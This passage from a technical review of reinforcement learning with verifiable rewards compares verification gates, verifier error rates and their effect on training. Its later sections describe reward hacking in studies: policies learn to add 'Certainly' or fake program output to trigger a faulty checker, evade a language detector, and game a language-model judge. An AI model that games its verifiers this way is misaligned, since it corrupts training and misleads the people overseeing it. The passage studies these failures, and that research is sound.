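The positive-only update comes in two versions, which weight hard problems differently. Suppose the verifier accepts all eight rollouts for an easy problem and one of eight for a hard one. If the software adds up the accepted rollouts across the batch, as in Xiong and colleagues' definition of RAFT, the easy problem contributes eight and the hard one contributes one. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) identify this greater weight on easy problems as a weakness of sampling every problem equally often. If the software first averages the accepted rollouts within each problem, both problems count equally.

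Averaging also changes what the training maximises. The acceptance probability p is the sum of π(y) over accepted rollouts, so its gradient is pS. Therefore

∇log p = ∇p / p = pS / p = S

Averaging the gradients of accepted rollouts gives the gradient of log p, where p is the probability that a rollout is accepted, while summing them follows the gradient of p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so averaging gives a problem with a 1% chance of acceptance a hundred times the weight that summing would.

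With a limited number of rollouts the effect is smaller, because most groups for a very hard problem contain no accepted answers to average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with N rollouts the weight is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is at most N. The table compares this weight with GRPO's at the same group size, computed from Davis and Recht's general formula. Each weight multiplies ∇p, the gradient of the acceptance probability p.

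| Chance of acceptance | Summed | Averaged, unlimited rollouts | Averaged, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a problem the model solves 90% of the time and one it solves 10% of the time, while averaging gives the harder problem about five times as much weight as the easier one.

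*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect on image classification, where ordinary supervised training can maximise the log-probability exactly. With enough samples, the averaging method closely matched supervised training, while REINFORCE with a standard baseline made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy. Davis and Recht, however, see no reason to prefer maximising the logarithm to maximising p itself, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum either way. They expect the best choice to vary by task.

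Hard problems can get extra weight even when the failures are kept. The practical version of the averaging method subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by that mean. In a group with one success out of eight, the success gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1. The failures help reduce noise and barely change the expected direction, because of the zero-gradient identity. According to *SERA* (2026), the only drawback in expectation is that N − 1 replaces N in the formula for the weight.

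Other positive-only updates keep more of GRPO. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that computes advantages relative to the group and then discards the negative ones. In its simplest form, each accepted rollout gets a weight of 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on the problem, so training stops reinforcing a problem once the model always solves it, whereas plain RAFT would continue. In the paper's comparison on mathematics problems with SmolLM3-3B, this method outperformed RAFT++, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. That division gives short successful rollouts as much total weight as long ones, and late in training the RAFT++ model often gave an answer with almost no reasoning.

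All these formulas concern the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, which equals the chance that the answer is correct only if the verifier makes no mistakes. When it wrongly accepts one answer to a very hard problem, averaging gives that answer the largest weight in the batch.

### Refuted and unproved answers

One of Chen and colleagues' problems illustrates the difference between a refuted answer and an unproved one. The task is to maximize xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. The correct answer is 1152.

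If a rollout's answer is 1000, substituting x = 8 and y = 6 refutes it, because the result is 1152. If the answer is 1152, the same substitution shows only that the maximum is at least 1152. A proof must also show that no other values give a larger result, which takes an argument about inequalities. Chen and colleagues' prover found one. If it had run out of attempts first, 1152 would have been left unproved, although it is correct. Correct answers often go unproved when the search is short. Their Lean system accepted only about 30% of correct answers with one proof attempt each, compared with nearly 90% with sixteen.

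Verifiers differ in which of these verdicts they can give. A failed unit test refutes a program if the test is right, but passing every test does not prove the program correct. A search for a formal proof can verify an answer, but failing to find one does not refute it. That would take a separate proof that the answer is wrong. A language model acting as judge can give either verdict, but either can be wrong. When Chen and colleagues gave such a judge the answer 1152, its reasoning relied on the unjustified assumption that x equals y and reached the wrong conclusion.

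Their Lean system returns 0 for both refuted and unproved answers, and the share of these answers that are correct appears to grow during training. At the start of their Qwen2.5-7B run, 50.9% of majority answers were correct and the verifier accepted 53.0%. By the end, these figures were 67.9% and 70.7%. If precision stayed at the 84.5% they measured, about 13% of the unverified majority answers were correct at the start and 28% at the end. Penalizing all unverified answers would therefore penalize correct ones more often as the model improved. With no penalty, the model would learn nothing from an answer such as 1000, which the verifier could easily have shown to be wrong.

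Under GRPO, the harm from an unproved correct answer depends on how the verifier works. If it checks each distinct answer once and the problem has only one correct answer, a missed proof usually means every rollout in the group gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. If each rollout submits its own proof or program, the verifier may accept one correct rollout and run out of time on another, and GRPO then makes the second one less likely.

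Rewarding verified answers with 1, unproved ones with 0 and refuted ones with −1 does not make unproved answers neutral, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with one verified, four unproved and three refuted rollouts, the mean is −0.25, and each unproved rollout gets an advantage of +0.38. With three verified, four unproved and one refuted, each unproved rollout gets −0.38. If four are unproved and four refuted, each unproved rollout gets +1, so training reinforces answers that the verifier never accepted. To keep unproved answers neutral, the software has to set their advantage to zero directly, either after the normalisation or in place of it.

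## Why a verification gate should cut false positives

The case for expecting a verification gate to reduce false positives rests on four premises:

1. Training makes a wrong answer more likely only by giving it a positive advantage.
2. The gate gives positive reward only to answers that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier accepts correct majority answers more often than wrong ones.
4. No other part of the training rewards unverified answers.

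If all four hold, training with the gate reinforces wrong answers less often than training on the consensus reward does, and a smaller share of the answers it reinforces are wrong.

### How each premise can fail

A wrong answer can become more likely without a positive advantage, through a penalty on another wrong answer or updates on other problems. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. For each problem with a wrong majority in a batch of 256, they also measured the cosine between the whole update and the direction an answer key would have given for that problem. The problem's own wrong label contributed 0.007 to the cosine, and the other problems contributed 0.075. A gate therefore helps more with small batches or repeated problems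 than with a large and varied batch.

Some systems that use a verifier give some rewards without its approval. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a method that sends the leading answers to a verifier when agreement among the rollouts is low, and skips the update if none passes. When agreement is high, the method rewards the majority answer without verification and, according to Shen and colleagues, uses it to train the verifier. A wrong answer that is popular enough can therefore earn a reward and train the verifier to accept it.

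The premise about the verifier's accuracy has an exact form. Let R be the share of correct majority answers that the verifier accepts (its recall) and F the share of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an accepted answer is correct = (odds that a majority answer is correct) × R/F

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has R/F = 1. It still lowers the number of false positives, because it rejects some answers, but it removes correct rewards in the same proportion. A fall in false positives alone therefore does not show that a verifier works.

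R/F can approach 1 when the verifier makes the same mistakes as the policy. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues have the policy summarise one solution for each distinct answer, compare the summaries and choose the most plausible as the label. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than TTRL. But a policy that generates a wrong solution may also choose it as the most plausible.

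Other parts of the training can also favour unverified answers. JURY-RL's fallback reward does this, so the last premise does not hold for the full system. The penalty for drifting from a reference model can do it less obviously. The reference model is usually the starting policy, so if that policy favoured a wrong answer, the penalty pulls the model back towards it. Shen and colleagues keep this penalty active even on problems where their gate gives no reward.

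### How JURY-RL checks an answer

Chen and colleagues write their gate on the majority answer as a formula. Let â be the majority answer, and let δ be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. A rollout with the answer a_i then gets the reward

r_i = δ · 1[a_i = â] + (1 − δ) · fallback_i

where 1[a_i = â] is 1 for rollouts that gave the answer â and 0 for the rest. The first term is the gate.

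Three language models, each with 32 billion parameters, prepare the proof for Lean. The first translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean's language up to eight times. The second compares the translations with the original wording and selects one it judges faithful. It is instructed to ignore whether the answer is right. The third tries up to 16 times to prove the translated statement, stopping as soon as Lean accepts a proof.

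Lean does not accept invalid proofs, yet the precision of the whole system is only 84.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the translation, since Lean can check a proof only against the statement it receives. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest odd prime, which is 3, and the translation leaves out the word "odd". Lean will then accept a valid proof that the answer is 2, and the correct answer will be impossible to prove. A translation with contradictory assumptions is worse, because every answer can be proved from a contradiction.

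The second model is meant to catch such errors, but it misses some. On MATH-500, 87.7% of the translations it passed were faithful, and it passed 94.9% of the faithful ones. On two benchmarks from outside the project, 80.1% and 82.1% of the translations it passed were faithful. An unfaithful translation does not always produce a false positive, because the altered statement may be impossible to prove. The gate still depends on a language model to judge whether the translation is faithful, but this is a narrower question than whether the answer is correct.

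Failing to produce any valid translation is safer, because the answer then goes unproved, which lowers recall but not precision. The first model wrote a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. The gate is therefore likely to reject answers more often on hard contest problems, where majority votes are also least reliable.

Even one check per group is slow. A training step with an answer key took about 100 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B. Lean verification added about 200 seconds when none of the 128 problem-answer pairs had come up before, compared with about 80 seconds for a judging model. The added time falls during training because the software stores each verdict and reuses it when the same pair comes up again.

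### How many wrong answers the gate would reward

At the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run, 50.9% of majority answers were correct, so the consensus reward would have gone to a wrong answer in the other 49.1% of groups. The Lean system accepted the majority answer in 53.0% of groups. If its precision on those answers was 84.5%, the gate rewarded a wrong answer in 0.530 × 0.155 = 8.2% of groups. Applying the judging model's precision of 75.9% and recall of 96.1% to the same majority answers gives the middle row of this table:

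| Reward rule | Groups that reward a correct majority | Groups that reward a wrong majority | Groups that withhold reward from a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus reward | 50.9% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Gate with a judging model | 48.9% | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Gate with Lean | 44.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |

By this estimate, the Lean gate removes five-sixths of the false positives and one in eight correct rewards. The judging model keeps more of the correct rewards, but also almost twice as many false positives as the Lean gate.

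The table combines numbers that Chen and colleagues measured separately, so it is an estimate rather than an observed result. The numbers are consistent with each other. With a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%, the Lean system should accept 50.9% × 0.880/0.845 = 53.0% of majority answers, which matches the reported share. The table also counts rewards rather than updates, so it includes unanimous groups.

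The gate's advantage over the consensus reward shrinks as training proceeds. By the last checkpoint, 67.9% of majority answers were correct and the verifier accepted 70.7%. Chen and colleagues report that precision stayed at around 85% throughout. The consensus reward would favour a wrong answer in 32.1% of groups and the gate in 11.0%, a ratio of about three to one, down from six to one at the start. The remaining wrong answers also seem to have been harder to catch, since these figures imply that the verifier accepted about 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at the end. The policy may have drifted towards errors that the verifier accepts, or training may have removed the easily rejected errors first.

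### Verifiers without formal proofs

Most verifiers in this literature are language models, and some can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy as its own verifier. The policy judges up to eight of the rollouts that gave the majority answer, and the problem stays in training only if more than half of the verdicts are positive. *CoVerRL* also trains the policy to judge better, using the majority answer as a correct example and the rarest answer as a wrong one.

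With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this verifier rejected about 22% of wrong solutions early in training and nearly 50% later, while rejecting about 5% of correct ones. The table compares it with other verifiers. The figures for wrong answers in the first two rows follow from the estimates above.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | R/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean system, Chen and colleagues | 88% | 17% | 5.3 |
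| Judging model, Chen and colleagues | 96% | 32% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after training as a verifier, Shen and colleagues | 90% | 18% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before that training, Shen and colleagues | 95% | 52% | 1.8 |
| Policy judging itself, early, Pan and colleagues | 95% | 78% | 1.2 |
| Policy judging itself, late, Pan and colleagues | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |

The rows come from different problems and models, so small differences between them mean little. But all the verifiers accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, and they differ mainly in how many wrong answers they accept.

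Even the weak verifier in the last two rows helped. When Pan and colleagues removed the filter and kept everything else, the accuracy of first attempts fell from 69.0% to 67.1% on MATH-500 and from 9.8% to 7.1% on AIME 2024. Training a verifier on majority labels can also fail badly. In another version, without balanced positive and negative examples, the verifier learned to reject almost everything, and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

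### Replacing a rejected majority

Rejecting a wrong majority answer prevents a harmful update but does not make the correct answer more likely. Shen and colleagues therefore added a second check to their system, TRUER. If the verifier rejects the most frequent answer, TRUER checks the second most frequent. If the verifier rejects that too, or cannot decide, every rollout in the group gets zero reward.

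For the earlier 18/10/4 group, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome of the checks | Advantage of the 18 wrong rollouts | Advantage of the 10 correct rollouts | Advantage of the 4 other wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts the wrong majority | +0.88 | −1.13 | −1.13 |
| Verifier accepts neither answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier rejects the majority and accepts the correct runner-up | −0.67 | +1.48 | −0.67 |

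The first row matches the consensus reward and the last matches an answer key.

Shen and colleagues' verifier, which they call a "rectifier", is a language model that reads a problem and one solution, writes a short justification and gives a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 or more counts as acceptance. Training the rectifier requires some correct answers, so the method is not fully label-free. For the MATH-500 experiment, they set aside 130 problems with known answers, trained the rectifier on solutions to them, froze it and then trained the policy on the other 370. The rectifier's training gave extra weight to cases where popularity is misleading, with a correct minority solution counting about 32 times as much as a correct majority one.

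To isolate the effect on rewards, Shen and colleagues saved 92,160 responses from one training run and scored the same responses under both rules:

| | Consensus reward | TRUER |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses rewarded (false positives) | 4,012 | 1,081 |
| Correct responses not rewarded (false negatives) | 1,088 | 2,284 |
| Total errors | 5,100 | 3,365 |
| Correct responses rewarded | 56,596 | 55,400 |
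| Groups with a nonzero advantage | 2,557 | 2,105 |

False positives fell by 73.1% while correct rewards fell by only 2.1%, so the rectifier was not rejecting answers at random. But false negatives more than doubled, and about a sixth of the groups that would have contributed to training no longer did.

Most of the improvement came from withholding rewards rather than from finding better answers. Among 2,880 groups, TRUER replaced a wrong label with no label 357 times and with a correct one 48 times. It also withheld the reward from 99 correct majorities. The runner-ups it accepted were correct 48 times and wrong 25 times, whereas 98% of its rewards overall went to correct responses. This is probably because runner-ups are less likely to be correct, so a larger share of those the same verifier accepts are wrong. In one case the correct answer was 501, which no rollout had found. The rectifier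 rejected the majority answer of 2 and then gave the runner-up, 1, the highest possible score.

The second check changes the outcome on some problems. One problem asked about the domain of √(x − 1)/(x − 2), and training with the consensus reward made the wrong answer, 3, unanimous. TRUER rejected 3 and rewarded the correct minority answer in three training steps. The correct answer later became the majority, and the final model gave it in 24 of 32 attempts. On another problem, TRUER rejected the wrong majority answer in all eight visits but never found a replacement. The final model gave no correct answer in 32 attempts, the same result as with the consensus reward.

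### Filtering by votes alone

Some of this benefit is available without a verifier. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a rule that rewards the majority answer only if its share of the vote is large and it leads the runner-up by a clear margin. Shen and colleagues applied similar rules to their saved responses:

| Rule | False positives removed | Correct rewards kept | Groups with a nonzero advantage |
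|---|---|---|---|
| Margin threshold of 8 votes | 67.6% | 95.6% | 1,815 |
| Margin threshold of 10 votes | 74.7% | 93.9% | 1,714 |
| At least 24 of 32 votes | 87.6% | 77.2% | 1,179 |
| TRUER | 73.1% | 97.9% | 2,105 |

The 10-vote rule removes slightly more false positives than TRUER and needs no labelled problems or second model, but it also removes four percentage points more of the correct rewards. On these data, it is a serious alternative to the rectifier. Its main disadvantage is that it drops a third of the groups that could have contributed to training, and these are the closely contested problems, where GRPO's update is largest.

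A vote filter also cannot reject a wrong answer that nearly all the rollouts share. A margin of 10 would exclude the 18/10/4 group, where the lead is eight votes, but would reward a wrong answer with 28 votes. Pan and colleagues found that a filter based on vote share improved the labels early in training, but as the model's answers converged, fewer groups fell below the threshold and the labels became no better than TTRL's. They tested only low thresholds, 10% and 20% of the vote, so a stricter filter might have kept improving the labels for longer.

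### Do fewer false positives make a better model?

Shen and colleagues trained policies in nine combinations of model, problem set and rectifier, and TRUER ended with a higher pass@1 than TTRL in all nine. The gain was small in the setting used for the replay, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, where pass@1 was 69.6% with the consensus reward, 70.5% with TRUER and 70.9% with an answer key. Removing almost three-quarters of the false positives raised pass@1 by less than one percentage point, because even perfect rewards would have added only 1.3 points. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that many wrong labels do little harm.

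TRUER also uses more computing time per update. When Shen and colleagues let TTRL train for about the same number of GPU-hours, several of the gaps narrowed:

| Model and problems | TTRL | TTRL with equal GPU time | TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 56.1% | 59.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC23 | 79.7% | 78.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
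| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC23 | 49.5% | 47.5% | 60.2% |

The GPU time excludes training the rectifier. In the first row, extra training alone closes almost the whole gap, although TRUER led by 3.3 to 5.8 points across three random seeds at the original training length.

The Llama model gives the clearest evidence for checking answers. On AMC23, TRUER cut the share of positive rewards that went to wrong answers from 48.1% to 6.7%, and the model's final pass@32 was 75%, up from 50% with the consensus reward. Its pass@1 was still far below the 88.2% it reached with an answer key, probably partly because TRUER withheld rewards from 2,956 correct responses during training, compared with 221 for the consensus reward, and left only 415 groups with a nonzero advantage, compared with 630.

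The quality of the verifier also affects the trained model. On AIME 2024, a small rectifier with 1.7 billion parameters raised pass@1 from TTRL's 20.2% to 21.5% after its own training, but lowered it to 19.0% without that training. Each difference from TTRL is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test, so these results are weak evidence on their own.

### Giving verified answers extra votes

A verifier can also influence the vote without being able to block a reward. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) propose T³RL. For each rollout, a language model writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer. A rollout whose answer matches the program's output gets ω votes (ω = 5 in the best setting), and every other rollout keeps one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training proceeds as in TTRL.

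Suppose that in the 18/10/4 group, no wrong rollout passes the check and k of the ten correct ones do. The correct answer then has 10 + 4k votes against 18, so it wins if at least three correct rollouts pass and ties if two do. If only one or none passes, the wrong majority answer still earns the reward, although no program supported it. T³RL therefore lacks a gate's main safeguard, but it never leaves a group without a label.

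T³RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The results by difficulty on MATH-500 were:

| Level | TTRL | T³RL | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
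| 3 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 72.0% | 2.3 | 3.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 | 4.3% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that harder problems benefit more, which is true in relative terms, but the gain in percentage points is flat from level 3 upwards. The relative gain keeps rising mainly because the starting accuracy falls. The AIME result also fits poorly with the explanation that verification corrects false majorities. AIME had the largest gain of the three benchmarks, but verification changed the label on only 5.4% of its problems, compared with 10.8% for AMC and 12.9% for MATH-500.

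On AIME, letting a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters execute code, rather than judge solutions by reading alone, raised the policy's score from 18.3% to 20.8%.

Liao and colleagues also tested very large values of ω, which nearly ignore unverified rollouts, and found them less reliable than a moderate weight. Their verifier classified only 73.2% of rollouts correctly, so relying on it alone discards many correct answers and promotes some wrong ones. An even smaller verifier, with half a billion parameters, made the results worse than TTRL's.

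The largest gain came from logic puzzles in which each of two characters either always tells the truth or always lies. The verifier translated the policy's solution into logical constraints, and Z3, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all be true, checked them. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%. Z3 can settle puzzles of this size exactly, so errors in the check would come mainly from the translation into constraints.

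## When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A verification gate treats every accepted answer as correct, but most verifiers accept some wrong ones. The harm depends partly on how often this happens, but more on whether the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass.

### When noisy rewards still improve a model

A verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is its recall, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a flawless verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. By the earlier estimates, Chen and colleagues' Lean system has a J of about 0.71, while the policy that judged itself in Pan and colleagues' experiment started at about 0.17.

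Correct rollouts receive an average reward of TPR and wrong ones receive FPR, so the two averages differ by J. If a fraction p of the rollouts are wrong, the overall average is TPR − Jp. Correct rollouts are then Jp above it on average, and wrong ones are J(1 − p) below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by J/σ.

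Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into an equation for how p changes during training. In the simplest case, the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong kind of solution to a problem, and

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": as long as J stays above zero, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends.

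They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
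| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every row. The experiments were too short to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time, but in their equation this holds only while about half the answers are wrong. If the verifier misjudges 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, progress is about three times slower than with a flawless verifier once only 10% of answers are wrong, and the gap keeps growing after that. On a fixed budget, random noise therefore lowers final accuracy.

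The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives. The equation fits this result early in training. While most answers are wrong, as they were here, frequent false positives increase σ, which makes each update smaller. Rad and colleagues link the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since the remaining error shrinks faster if the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

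Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate a lot of noise if the noise affects whole groups. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and, for each group, reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If the probability is 20%, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, so it still has the correct sign. The model's score, which is roughly the share of unit tests it passed, stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, but fell sharply once noise reached 40%.

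These results don't fully support the paper's title. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems. The form of the noise also mattered. At a noise rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while reversing individual rollouts lowered it to 86.4%, although J was 0.8 in both cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a Llama-3.1-8B run that collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was still 0.4 in that run, which should only have slowed learning.

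### Why an average J can mislead

Majority voting without a verifier accepts every majority answer, right or wrong. As a test of whether that answer is correct, it has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1, so J = TPR − FPR = 0.

Training on votes can still help, because the rewards go to individual rollouts and J differs from problem to problem. When the majority answer is correct, the vote gives the same rewards as an answer key, so J = 1 for that problem. In the earlier 18/10/4 group, where the majority was wrong, the vote rewards none of the 10 correct rollouts and 18 of the 22 wrong ones, so J = 0 − 18/22 = −0.82. For a negative J, Rad and colleagues' equation implies that wrong answers will replace the correct ones unless updates from other problems prevent it.

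The same applies to a gate on the majority answer. The Lean system's J of 0.71 is an average over many proposed answers. If Lean accepts the wrong majority in the 18/10/4 group, J for that problem is −0.82, just as it would be without a gate. Because Chen and colleagues' software reuses stored verdicts, the same wrong answer would pass each time it won the vote. Random errors would do less harm, because a later verdict could correct an earlier one.

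### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the model can't learn to cause them. Systematic errors depend on other features of the problem or response, such as a particular word, and the model may learn to trigger or avoid them. The verifier's error rates can then change during training even though the verifier stays the same.

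Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact checker, added one type of error at a time, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. They then tested the models on 500 new sums:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen pass@1 | OLMo pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
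| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Qwen scored 64% and 69% after training, but the untrained model already scored 53.3% when sampled with less randomness.

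With the "Certainly" error, the models learned to begin with that word and then mostly solved the sum correctly. Soon the checker accepted nearly every response, right or wrong, so most advantages were zero and learning stalled. With "python", the models learned to replace the working that had led to correct answers with something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues used the conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a flawless verifier. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than others to the same problem. They trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

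| Phrase that always earned a reward | Initial responses containing it | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A common phrase that tended to appear with wrong answers caused a collapse. A rarer phrase of this kind did little harm, because learning to solve the sums made it less common before the model could exploit it. Phrases that tended to appear with correct answers became more common as those answers did, and learning then stalled.

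A lower initial error rate can lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that could pass by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct value. Training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives did less damage, because the models learned to avoid them. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then solved the sums. OLMo kept using English but added repeated words that confused the language detector.

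Egashira and colleagues chose simple triggers for a simple task. A trigger matters only if the model can produce it: an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier error tied to that word had no effect on it. But the main pattern also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Certain outputs can also trigger a language model used as a judge to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In a less extreme case, Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's score peaked at 87.1%. With one of 4 billion, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of what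 was correct, but a larger share of what the smaller one accepted was wrong. There was only one training run per judge, and the results don't show what the policy had learned to exploit.

Occasional use of an exact verifier can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one on one step in ten, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

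### A test suite with real gaps

The false positives in these arithmetic experiments were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied false positives from a test suite that people use for training. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps. One set of five runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and another set of five rewarded programs that passed the extra tests. The runs in each set used different random seeds. Zhang registered the main comparison and its success criterion before running the experiment.

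About 15% of the rollouts that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang then checked all 2,821 of these apparent false positives and found that only 47.6% contained wrong code, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In most other cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or ran into time limits. About 7% of all rewards therefore went to wrong programs. In two other model families, 45.4% and 62.8% of the apparent false positives contained wrong code.

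The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but had little measurable effect on new tasks. The model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, well within the registered margin of 1.5. However, training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

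Zhang also examined whether the model had learned to exploit the weak tests or had kept making mistakes that the tests missed. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. The share of false positives was already at its usual level in the first training steps and did not grow. On the task that produced the most lasting false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Untrained models also produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors, these outputs were at least as common in untrained models as after training, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

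In a registered follow-up with the two other model families, Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps and again found no growth. The result is convincing for one family, but for the other, the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so larger models could still learn to exploit such gaps.

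The false positives did not disappear either, although Rad and colleagues' equation implies that they should when J is positive. A likely reason is that the tests accept the same wrong program every time. Such a program gets the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO gives both the same advantage when they occur in the same group. In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests.

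The wrong programs also had no common feature that triggered the reward. A model that learns to write "Certainly" earns rewards on every sum, but a bug that passes three weak tests earns them on only one task. This probably explains why the real test suite did so much less damage than the artificial errors. Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the model can learn to trigger make it plateau or collapse, and other systematic errors cause a gradual or limited loss. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

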